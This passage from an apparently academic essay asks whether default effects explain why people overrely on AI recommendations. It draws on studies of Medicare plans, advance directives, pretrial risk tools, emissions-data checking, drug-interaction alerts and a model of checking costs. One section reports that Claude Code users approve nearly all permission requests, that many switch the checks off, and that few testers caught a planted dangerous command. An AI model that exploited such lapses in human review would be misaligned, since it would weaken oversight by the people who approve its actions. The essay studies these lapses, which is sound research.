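where *v\** is the value of the option she would choose, *v*<sub>d</sub> is the value of the default and *c* is the cost of choosing, including her time and attention. The worse the default, the larger the left side becomes, and the more people should act. The 65-year-old without internet access followed the same rule in the vaccination example.

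This rule fits the Medicare figures only if almost everyone finds choosing very burdensome. Returning to the old plan would have cost at most $72 a year in premiums, so a person who lost $1,112 in drug spending would have been at least $1,040 better off going back, if she valued the drugs at their price. On that assumption, the rule implies that 3.4% of people don't mind choosing at all, 4.2% would give up some amount up to $1,040 to avoid it, and 92.4% would give up more than $1,040. It is hard to believe that so many people would give up that much when they already know their old plan and have almost nothing to look up.

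Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also checked whether the same people chose actively each time. If each person found choosing equally hard every time, only about 4% would choose actively on one occasion but not the other. Among 32,852 people whose plans closed, the figure was 26.5%. Of those who had actively chosen the closing plan, only about a quarter made an active choice again. The researchers conclude that people's attention comes and goes for reasons largely unrelated to what they stand to lose.

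The dollar figures may overstate the stake. A patient who loses access to one drug can often take another of the same type, and if all drugs of a type were perfect substitutes, the average loss from reassignment would fall from 6.4% of drug consumption to 2.1%. The members were also older, poorer and often ill, and many may not have known how much they had at stake or that they could switch. However, people with a badly fitting plan found out at the pharmacy counter that it did not cover their prescriptions, and most still did not change it.

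In laboratory and survey experiments, by contrast, people pay much more attention when the stakes are higher. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that experiments inherently focus people's attention on the task, while everyday life does not. An insurance clerk reviewing AI recommendations is somewhere in between, because she has the claim in front of her but the screen may not show the consequences of a mistake.

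### End-of-life care

An advance directive is a document that records what treatment a patient wants if she later becomes unable to say so. One question is whether doctors should aim mainly to keep her comfortable or to keep her alive for as long as possible, which is among the most important choices she can make.

In a trial led by the physician Scott Halpern, seriously ill patients filled in forms with the comfort option, the life-extension option, or neither already marked. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 61% chose comfort when the form had no default and 77% when comfort was the default. When life extension was the default, 57% kept it, compared with at most 39% who chose it when there was no default.

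*Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, also found large differences. When comfort was the default, 32.6% of patients chose life extension, compared with 66.0% when life extension was the default. This comparison is safer than one with no default, because the study used two forms without a default and their results differed. Compared with one of them, the comfort default doubled the share choosing comfort from 16.3% to 32.6%, and the life-extension default raised the share choosing life extension from 37.2% to 66.0%. On the other, 58.1% chose life extension, so the life-extension default added only about eight points.

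According to CHIBE's *Default Options Influence End-Of-Life-Care Preferences* (2013), Halpern's explanation is that patients cannot be expected to have deep-seated preferences about choices they rarely face and find hard to think about. This supports the distinction between a choice that matters little and one on which the person has no firm view. It also weakens the saved-effort explanation, because changing the answer on a form takes seconds. A patient who does not know what she wants may keep the marked option because she takes it as advice, or because leaving it alone is less painful than thinking about her own death.

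A directive takes effect only later, if at all, and a patient can usually revise it, so accepting a default on the form does not prove that she would accept one at the bedside. But seriously ill people have good reason to choose carefully, and the defaults still influenced what many of them chose.

### Importance and motivation across many defaults

The largest pooled analysis of default studies, by Jachimowicz and colleagues, did not test whether defaults have less effect on important decisions. It found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. The researchers suggest that the importance of the decision and the strength of the person's preference may explain these differences, but say they lacked the data to examine either.

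They did examine whether the choice had a real financial consequence, such as giving part of one's participation fee to charity. This measure comes closest to a personal stake, and it did not explain why some defaults worked better than others. But the measure is crude, because it puts a small donation from that fee in the same category as a large purchase.

In the pooled analysis, defaults worked better in consumer choices and, less clearly, worse in environmental ones. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article for general readers by the same researchers, suggests that a default may sway people more when they care less. Few people, for example, care enough about search engines to replace the one that came with their browser, whereas environmental questions arouse strong feelings. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how much the people in the 58 comparisons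 cared. *Nudges for people who think* (Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell, 2025) points out that if strength of preference is the real explanation, the subject area is only a rough stand-in for it. The paper proposes that a theory of nudging should include how important the choice is to the person, and it criticises the usual picture of people as mentally lazy. Someone who puts little effort into a choice may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it is not worth more.

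Subject area, the other study characteristics and three proposed mechanisms together left most of the variation unexplained. The share of variation due to real differences between studies fell only from 98% to 92%. Personal stakes could explain much of what remains, but so could many other factors.

Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *Motivated by Default*, measured motivation directly. In three online experiments, they asked 635, 534 and 544 British participants how committed they were to a goal such as healthy eating and why they pursued it. The participants then made a choice related to that goal, with or without a default.

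| Choice | Without the default | With the default |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy product in an imaginary online supermarket | chosen 27% of the time | chosen 33% of the time |
| Environmentally friendly features for an imaginary flat | 6.2 of 14 chosen | 11.7 of 14 chosen |
| Five extra minutes of unpaid survey questions | 37.4% agreed | 46.9% agreed |

The default worked in all three experiments. People who cared more about healthy eating or sustainability also chose the corresponding option more often, whether or not it was the default. If defaults work best on people who care little, the default should have had a larger effect on the less motivated participants. Van Gestel and colleagues found no significant difference like this in any experiment.

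The researchers consider it premature to conclude that motivation does not matter, because most of their participants were already fairly motivated. In the experiment with the flat, only about a fifth scored below the midpoint of the motivation scales. The first two choices were also hypothetical, and the third took only five minutes. The defaults also served the goals that the more motivated participants already had. The experiments are therefore some evidence against a strong version of the premise, but no participant had a good reason to resist the default.

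The time available may also matter. The four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* varied how long people had to decide, and the default had little or no advantage when they had longer. But in the field, plenty of time was not enough to overcome the default. The employees had months to change their contributions, and Medicare members had years to change their plans. Extra time probably helps only if people spend it on the decision.

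### Deciding for someone else

In the cases so far, the person choosing has also lived with the result. But a reviewer may have only a small personal stake in a decision, while the person it is about (the subject) has a very large one.

Jachimowicz and colleagues coded whether each choice in their analysis mainly benefited the person making it or other people, and found that this did not explain the size of the default effect. Defaults therefore seem to work about as well on altruistic choices as on selfish ones. But choosing for another person's benefit differs from choosing in that person's place. A man who registers as an organ donor benefits strangers, yet he is deciding about his own body and may have strong views on it. The clerk who approves a payment has no comparable connection to the claim.

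The analysis included some decisions that people make for others, such as parents' food choices for their children and decisions about resuscitating newborn babies, but it gives no separate estimate for them. Parents would also be a poor model for a clerk, because a parent whose baby may die has a very large personal stake in the decision.

A doctor who signs a pre-filled order is a better model of a person reviewing AI output. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software fills in 30 opioid tablets after a minor operation, and the doctor would have prescribed 10 on a blank form. Changing the number takes her a few seconds. If she leaves it, the patient goes home with 20 tablets too many and a higher risk of becoming dependent on them. The same software might also fill in the generic version of a blood pressure drug instead of the branded one, which matters much less to most patients because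 both contain the same active ingredient. The doctor may have little at stake herself in either case.

If a doctor accepts the pre-filled generic drug but corrects the pre-filled number of tablets, she is responding to the patient's stake even though she gains little herself. If she accepts both, a high stake for the patient is not enough to make her check. A hospital could look for this pattern by changing the pre-filled values and comparing prescriptions before and after. A change in prescribing would show only that the default had an effect, so the hospital would also need to know what each patient needed to find out whether doctors accept bad defaults. Doctors may also have firmer views on one drug than on the other, in which case stakes alone would not explain a difference between the two.

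In a cleaner experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to choose either for themselves or for a stranger, and would give half of each group a default. If the first premise is right, the default should have a larger effect on people choosing for a stranger. That could be because they have less to gain, or because they know less about what the stranger wants and so have a weaker preference. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to tell some participants exactly what the stranger wants. Both explanations often apply to a reviewer, because she does not live with the result and cannot be sure what the right result is.

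At most, then, defaults tend to work best when little is at stake. The pay gradient in retirement saving and the small rise in active choice among Medicare members point that way, but they do not establish a general rule. Most of the Medicare members with the most to lose kept a plan that served them badly, and seriously ill patients often kept the option already marked on a form. High stakes seem to protect people from a bad default only if they notice the stakes when deciding, know they can change the outcome and have some idea of what they prefer. If any of these conditions is missing, an employer who wants reviewers to resist wrong AI recommendations may achieve little by raising the penalty for mistakes.

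## Whether an AI recommendation is a default

If the insurance clerk does nothing with the water damage claim, it stays open and nobody receives 400 euros. The AI's figure is therefore not a default, even though approving it is the quickest way to finish the claim. For the employees in the retirement plan and the members of Medicare, the default was also the option that took the least effort. With AI outputs, the option that takes the least effort can differ from the default, so the second premise depends on how an organisation arranges its reviews.

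### Five ways to arrange a review

| Arrangement | Example | If the reviewer does nothing | Response that takes the least effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output takes effect unless someone vetoes it | Software pays a claim after 24 hours unless the clerk stops it | The AI's output takes effect | Let the output stand |
| The reviewer confirms a pre-filled answer | The payment field already contains 400 euros | Nothing goes out | Confirm the AI's answer |
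| The case waits until someone signs | A coding agent asks for permission to delete files | The action does not happen | Ignore the request, or sign if the work has to go on |
| The reviewer dismisses a warning | Prescribing software warns that two drugs interact | The prescription waits | Dismiss the warning |
| Advice appears after the reviewer has answered | A radiologist records her reading and then sees the AI's | Her own answer stands | Keep her own answer |

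The AI's output is fully a default only in the veto arrangement, where it takes effect unless the reviewer objects. A pre-filled answer is a default only for a reviewer who is going to submit something, like the doctor whose software filled in 30 opioid tablets. In the other arrangements, if the reviewer does nothing, either the work stops or the reviewer's own answer stands.

Aviation researchers have compared vetoing with signing for decades, under the names management by exception and management by consent. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a planned system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through imagined incidents. Stepping in early was appealing but hard to justify, because it slowed traffic and added to the controller's workload.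 Stepping in late was just as difficult. A veto can therefore be much harder than pressing a button, even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

Requiring approval does not guarantee a careful check either. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports an experiment in which 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios with automation that needed their consent before it acted. Some air traffic control instructions contained incompatible goals, and the automation carried out others inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. Doing nothing would have blocked the wrong action, but the pilots had to continue the descent and could not leave the request unanswered.

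The 206 airline pilots surveyed for *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred automation that waits for consent, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts on its own when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The shift for less critical tasks fits the idea that people hand over more when less depends on the result. But this is a stated preference about delegating tasks, and a pilot who delegates a minor task may still catch the automation's errors.

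### Effort, endorsement and ownership

Researchers usually explain default effects by saying that keeping the default saves effort, that people take it as a recommendation, or that people feel they already have it and would lose something by giving it up.

Accepting AI advice, like accepting a default, can save two kinds of effort: the effort of responding, such as typing a new figure instead of pressing "approve", and the effort of checking, which is what a reviewer needs to judge a case independently. Redesigning a button changes only the effort of responding. Checking can still take a clerk a lot of effort when accepting and rejecting each take one click. According to the survey *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes, and their reliance on AI depends on both the value of the decision and the effort of getting it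 right.

Implied endorsement carries over even more directly, because a recommendation is an explicit endorsement. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as advice, which gives this part of the comparison some support. However, explicit endorsement also makes the comparison less useful. If an AI system is right about 95 claims in 100 and the clerk would be right about 80, she has a good reason to follow it that doesn't depend on what happens if she does nothing. By contrast, people kept the Medicare drug plans they were randomly assigned, even though nobody had judged those plans suitable.

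The sense of already having the option is the part of the default effect that applies least to AI recommendations. The clerk doesn't feel that she owns the 400 euros the AI recommends. She might feel something similar under a veto arrangement if the claimant already had the money, because correcting a mistake would mean taking it back. When the AI's advice comes after she has given her own answer, this effect favors her answer, because it is the one she already has.

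### Following the default or trusting the machine

Trust changes what a reviewer believes about the case. A default can change what she does without changing what she believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, separate the two in a mathematical model. A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. She loses *c*<sub>J</sub> if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble and *c*<sub>R</sub> if she releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of trouble, she should release the defendant when

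*p* ≤ *c*<sub>J</sub> / (*c*<sub>J</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>).

Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and the judge loses an extra amount Δ if she releases the defendant against this advice and turns out to be wrong. She might face an audit or public anger, or she might simply feel worse about the mistake. She then releases the defendant only when

*p* ≤ *c*<sub>J</sub> / (*c*<sub>J</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub> + Δ).

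For example, suppose *c*<sub>J</sub> is 1, *c*<sub>R</sub> is 3 and Δ is 2. The limit is 25% without the extra loss and about 17% with it. A judge who would have put the risk at 15% sees the recommendation and raises her estimate to 20% because she trusts it. That increase alone would not change her decision, because 20% is still below 25%. But the extra loss lowers the limit to about 17%, so she jails a defendant whom she would have released at the same estimate without that loss.

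This is only a theory, but it makes the second premise more precise. It also raises a problem for the whole argument, because Δ is part of the judge's personal stake. If she loses more from mistakes made against the advice than from mistakes made with it, giving her more to lose can make her defer more.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people trust an AI's recommendation or accept it because it is the default. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants showed little bias when choosing between job applicants without suggestions. When the AI made severely biased suggestions, participants followed them about 90% of the time. They may have thought the AI knew something about the applicants, or been glad not to compare the applications themselves.

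*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) came closer to separating the explanations by presenting the same advice in different ways. In online experiments, 1,156 participants estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would not repay a loan. Each person judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100%. One group saw no advice, another saw the algorithm's estimate beside an empty scale, and a third saw the estimate with the matching answer already marked. A fourth group answered alone, then saw the estimate and answered again. A fifth received explanations, and a sixth learned the outcome after each case.

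Marking the algorithm's estimate as the answer in advance did not significantly change participants' accuracy compared with just showing it, which suggests that marking did not make them follow the algorithm much more often. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants, and groups that matched it more often tended to score higher, so a large increase in following should have raised their scores. But the marked answer saved participants only a click, and Green and Chen did not plant errors to test whether it led people to accept more wrong estimates.

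The group that answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate did best. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its final scores were 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans, compared with 0.774 and 0.802 for people who saw the estimate from the start. The algorithm therefore helped people even after they had recorded their own answer. The answer-first group's initial answers were also better than those of the group without advice, apparently because its members had learned from the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases. They had to answer a second time either way, so keeping their first estimate saved them little work.

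Answering first does not always protect people from bad advice. Earlier research had found that people are less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion after making their own decision. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), however, participants who answered first overrelied on the AI about as much as those who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. After answering, they were shown why the AI's answer was better than their own, which was probably more persuasive than an ordinary explanation. No default favoured the AI here, so persuasion better accounts for the overreliance.

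Advice given after an initial answer does not always change the final decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who received advice stated a preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a binding decision. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave compared with a group that decided alone. How much to give to charity has no obvious right answer, so this result may not extend to insurance claims or scans.

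### Checking an AI's figures in emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the effort of rejecting AI suggestions while keeping the suggestions the same. The 2,784 participants, all US residents, looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They had to decide whether the value shown above each table, such as the emissions of a certain type for 2020, was correct. The values were presented as an AI's, but the researchers had written them, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make in this task.

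They varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- **Correction:** half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.
- **First impression:** the first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- **Payment:** half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

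The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong values and three with right ones. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong values than people who only had to mark errors, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was therefore no lower, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

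The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's values in general. By the definitions used for reviewers, overreliance rose and underreliance fell. Saved effort explains the rise in overreliance well, but the fall in underreliance may have another cause. Someone who has to write down the right value must look for it, and may discover that the AI's value was right after all.

The first three values made no meaningful difference to how people treated the rest. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, leading to slightly more corrections but no gain in accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger stakes.

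Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong values, while sceptical participants rejected more right values but were still more accurate overall. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. It suggests that trust affects overreliance even when the effort of responding is the same, though the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

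The sceptics also had an advantage they would not have in most workplaces, because four of the seven values were wrong. Rejecting every value would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for accepting every value. If the AI had been right in 95% of cases, the sceptics' extra rejections would mostly have been mistakes.

The difficulty of the case made a much larger difference than any of the three changes. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. One table had a correct value that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

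### Medication alerts

Doctors usually override the warnings in their prescribing software, which suggests that people don't simply follow machines. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings in different health systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians in a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts in 2020, or 92.2%. Many of these systems look up drugs in a database and do not use machine learning, but the doctor is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI's warning.

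The arrangement explains why these figures are compatible with high acceptance of AI advice elsewhere. When the warning appears, the doctor has already chosen a drug. Dismissing the warning lets her finish the prescription, whereas obeying it means finding another drug or changing the dose. Busy reviewers can therefore ignore a machine when that is the easiest thing to do. Their behaviour then looks like the opposite of automation bias, even though they may be as short of time as the clerk who approves every figure.

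But a doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason physicians gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some presumably did so while keeping the drug, though others may have picked whichever reason let them continue.

Dismissing most alerts may also be correct. The review describes a large medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. But dismissing alerts can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to overlook the true ones.

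Doctors often accept some kinds of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers unsafe. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of them, or 63%. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The patient's history seems to have mattered even more. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such painkillers before, but only about 4% of the alerts for other patients (37 of 949).

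If saving effort were the only reason, these clinicians should have dismissed most of the warnings for both groups. Instead, they treated the same kind of warning differently depending on what else they knew. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again, or been reluctant to change a familiar treatment.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

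Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. For a long time, it asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. If the user did nothing, the action did not happen, so the default outcome was the cautious one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users still accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

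Users kept acting against the default because leaving it in place would have stopped work they had asked for. A simple theory of defaults would predict that they would leave it in place. Many also avoided the permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

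Most requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show overreliance. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. During each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The default, the buttons and the agent were the same throughout, so the drop probably reflects habit or fatigue.

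The testers were not working on their own projects, and a wrong approval could not damage anything they owned. Their behaviour fits the idea that people rely too much on AI when they have little at stake, but the test had no comparison group with more at stake. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it used these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

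Users reject 39% of plans when Claude Code asks them to approve one for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual requests. The agent is the same and work waits for the user's answer in both cases, so neither general trust in the machine nor the default can easily explain the difference. Plans come up less often, and users know what they want from a task even if they can't judge a particular command. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes, without having found a mistake.

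Doctors who dismiss alerts and programmers who approve commands both press the button that lets them get on with their work, although the doctors are overruling the machine and the programmers are accepting its recommendation. This is good evidence that effort matters more than what happens if the reviewer does nothing, but it is not conclusive. Most alerts are unimportant and most commands are harmless, so people who judged each machine only by its record would make the same choices.

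### Switching which response takes effort

Researchers could separate effort from trust by keeping the advice the same and switching which response takes more work. Suppose participants check 100 insurance claims, each with an AI recommendation to pay or refuse, 20 of them deliberately wrong. One group can accept a recommendation with one click but must copy out a 20-character code to reject it. A second group must enter the code to accept instead. A third group can do either with one click, and a fourth judges the claims without any advice.

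Copying a code is deliberately pointless. If participants had to write a reason or find the correct amount, as in the emissions experiment, the task would also make them think about the case. It would then be unclear whether they changed their answers because of the extra work or because of what they learned from it.

The two explanations predict different results, which the following invented figures illustrate.

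| | Accepting is easier | Rejecting is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **If effort decides:** wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 |
| **If effort decides:** right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 4 | 28 |
| **If trust decides:** wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 10 |
| **If trust decides:** right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 8 | 8 |

The real result would probably lie in between. When rejecting is easier, participants might accept fewer wrong recommendations but still err more often on those cases than a group without advice. The drop in acceptance would measure the effect of effort, and the remaining gap between the two groups would show how much the advice still misled people when accepting it was no longer easier.

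*Bias in the Loop* covers half of this experiment because it made rejecting the AI's recommendation harder but never made accepting it harder. Green and Chen's marked answers come close to testing the other part of the question, but they changed the effort by only a click. Neither study can show whether people would overrule an AI as readily as doctors dismiss alerts if overruling it were easier than accepting its recommendation.

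The experiment would still not test defaults in the strict sense, because every participant would have to respond. To test them, the researchers could set a time limit for each claim and vary whether the AI's recommendation or its opposite takes effect when time runs out. They could also vary how much participants gain from a correct decision. If people with little at stake overrely on the AI to save effort, a larger gain should narrow the gap between the group for whom accepting is easier and the group for whom rejecting is easier. If both groups accept wrong recommendations because they believe them, a larger gain will help only if it leads participants to check and they can see the mistake.

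## What a reviewer's personal stake is and why it should matter

The third premise is that reviewers differ in their personal stake, as people offered a vaccine do. A resident who ignores her vaccination letter may fall ill, while an insurance clerk who approves the wrong payment for water damage may never hear of the claim again. The premise is hard to test because people use "stakes" to mean at least five different things, which often don't occur together.

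### Five kinds of stake

A reviewer has a personal stake in a decision if she has to live with the outcome, as the resident does, if she earns more for accurate decisions, if someone may blame her for a mistake, or if she takes pride in her work and would feel bad about an error that nobody else notices. The subject's stake is what the decision means for the person it is about, and it influences the reviewer only if she cares about that person or has to answer for the result.

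Three imagined reviewers have very different combinations of these stakes.

| | Salaried doctor reviewing an insurance claim | Programmer checking AI-written code for a personal project | Online participant in an experiment with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for the reviewer | None | She lives with the bugs | None |
| Pay for accuracy | None | None | A small bonus |
| Blame | Depends on whether anyone audits her decisions | None | Almost none |
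| Professional pride | Can be strong | Can be strong | Probably weak |
| Subject's stake | A patient may go without treatment | There is no separate subject | None, because the case is invented |

The programmer working on a personal project is the reviewer most like the person offered a vaccine, because if she accepts code that deletes her photos, she loses them. If she accepts the same code at work, it may delete the photos of a million customers, while she may face only an awkward meeting. The people affected then have far more at stake than she did in her personal project, but she may have less.

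In health insurance, a reviewer can have far less at stake than the patient, who may wait in pain for a decision that doesn't affect the reviewer's salary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use of AI in reviewing claims, and Medicare is testing AI for approving several services in advance. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have complained of errors and delays in that trial.

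A reviewer can also have a large personal stake that is unrelated to accuracy. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, who reviewed patients' cases during nearly 15 years at the American insurer Cigna. Nurses rather than an AI prepared her files, but like a reviewer of AI output, she could accept or correct their work. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a denial.

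By Day's account, her bosses did not want to hear about such mistakes, told her to work faster and warned that she might lose her job. Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on these decisions. Day had a lot at stake, but it depended on her speed rather than her accuracy. An employer who wants careful reviews has to consider what reviewers can lose their jobs for, as well as how much they have to lose. Day corrected files even though it slowed her down, presumably because she took pride in her work or cared about the patients. One doctor's account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that pride and concern for the people affected can sometimes outweigh a threat from an employer.

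### Preference and judgement

Even a reviewer who bears the whole result differs from the resident, who can decide according to what she wants. The insurer asks the clerk for the correct figure, regardless of what the clerk would like it to be.

This matters because, as the vaccination studies suggest, defaults have less influence on people with firm preferences. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021), a review of research on when nudges work, reaches the same conclusion about nudges in general. For example, a default that put part of people's tax refunds into a savings account had no effect on those who already planned to spend the money. A default that encouraged people to reuse their towels had a much smaller effect on very environmentally conscious people, who intended to reuse them anyway. The review therefore proposes an inverted U, in which nudges have the most influence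 on people who are ambivalent or indifferent and the least on people with strong preferences in either direction. It presents this curve as a hypothesis, since few studies have tested it directly and most concern simple, uncontroversial behaviour.

The clerk does not prefer 300 euros to 400, so she has no preference that could make her override the AI. A larger stake gives her a reason to want the right answer, but she can find it only by examining the claim. A large stake therefore leads to resistance less directly for a reviewer than for the resident, and it may not do so at all if checking is too difficult.

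Once the clerk has examined the claim, her judgement can influence her decision as a preference would. If she believes that the repairs cost 250 euros, she has a reason to reject the AI's figure, just as a convinced opponent of the vaccine has a reason to throw the letter away. Unlike a preference, however, a judgement can be mistaken, so a confident clerk may reject correct figures.

Many reviews involve both. The programmer with the personal project knows whether she wants her photos sorted by date, but she may not know whether a command is safe to run. A manager who reviews an AI's shortlist of job applicants may also have a favourite, and that preference would make her more willing to overrule the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

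### Inattention to unimportant decisions

Bonander and colleagues' explanation of the Uppsala results does not require a preference. It uses a model from Löfgren and Nordblom's *A theoretical framework of decision making explaining the mechanisms of nudging* (2020). As Bonander and colleagues use the model, a person who thinks a decision is important considers the options and picks the one she prefers, so a nudge changes little. If she thinks it is unimportant, she chooses inattentively, and a small feature of the situation, such as which option is preselected, can determine her choice.

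Hotel towels are a standard example. *Three economists strengthen the nudging expertise at government agencies*, a summary by the Swedish research institute SNS of a report that Löfgren and Nordblom wrote with Fredrik Carlsson, describes how hotels have guests hang up a towel to show that it doesn't need washing. Few guests care much about this choice, so hotels can easily influence it. People are harder to nudge when a choice is important to them or when they have a strong habit, such as driving to work.

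On this account, if the clerk thinks the water damage claim is unimportant, she may approve it without ever considering whether to check it. This part of the comparison does not depend on what she wants, so it applies to reviewers more easily than the inverted U does. It also suggests an easy remedy. Reminding her what the payment means to the claimant might make her more attentive, even if her pay and job security stay the same.

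However, the resident decides about the vaccine once, while the clerk may process forty claims in a day. Each claim can feel minor to the clerk even if it matters a great deal to the claimant. Habit also leads a reviewer who always presses "approve" to follow the AI's recommendations, even though it makes someone who always drives resist a nudge towards the bus.

The evidence for the model's account of attention is mixed. *Sustainability preferences and financial decision-making among mutual fund investors* (Löfgren and Nordblom, 2022) surveyed Swedish investors and found that financial information had less influence on those who chose inattentively. A reviewer who isn't paying attention may similarly overlook a document that contradicts the AI. But these investors were choosing what to do with their own savings, so having money at stake did not ensure that they paid attention. A preference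 did not ensure action either, since 38% of the investors who were motivated by sustainability had never actively invested in a sustainable fund.

The research that de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel reviewed is a more direct challenge. If nudges work through inattention, they should work better on people who are distracted, short of time or low in self-control. Most studies found they worked about equally well on these people and on comparison groups. The comparison groups may not have been thinking carefully either, and few studies encouraged people to deliberate. Still, inattention does not seem necessary for a nudge to work. If a recommendation also influences people who are paying attention, a stake that makes a reviewer attentive will not remove all of the recommendation's influence.

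### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer may also notice that she could check a case and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when this happens and go on to test a remedy in an experiment. They build on a model from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, in which a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the task herself. The rule uses five quantities:

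- *P*<sub>AI</sub> is the probability that the AI's recommendation is correct.
- *P*<sub>H</sub> is the probability that the reviewer is correct if she judges the case independently.
- γ (gamma) is what she gains from a correct final decision.
- β (beta) is what she loses from a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the checking cost, meaning the time and effort of judging independently.

Her result depends on what she does and whether the final decision is right.

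| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | γ | −β |
| Judge independently | γ − λ | −β − λ |

If she accepts, she gains γ with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and loses β the rest of the time, so on average she gets

*P*<sub>AI</sub>γ − (1 − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)β = *P*<sub>AI</sub>(γ + β) − β.

If she judges independently, her own accuracy replaces the AI's and she pays the checking cost whether or not she is right:

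*P*<sub>H</sub>(γ + β) − β − λ.

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Removing β from both sides and dividing by γ + β gives

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β).

The reviewer's personal stake in accuracy is γ + β, which is how much better off she is when she is right than when she is wrong. If checking took no time or effort, she would accept only when the AI was at least as accurate as she was. Because it does, she also accepts from an AI that is somewhat less accurate, and the smaller her stake, the less accurate it can be.

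Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer would be right 90% of the time, and checking costs her 0.05.

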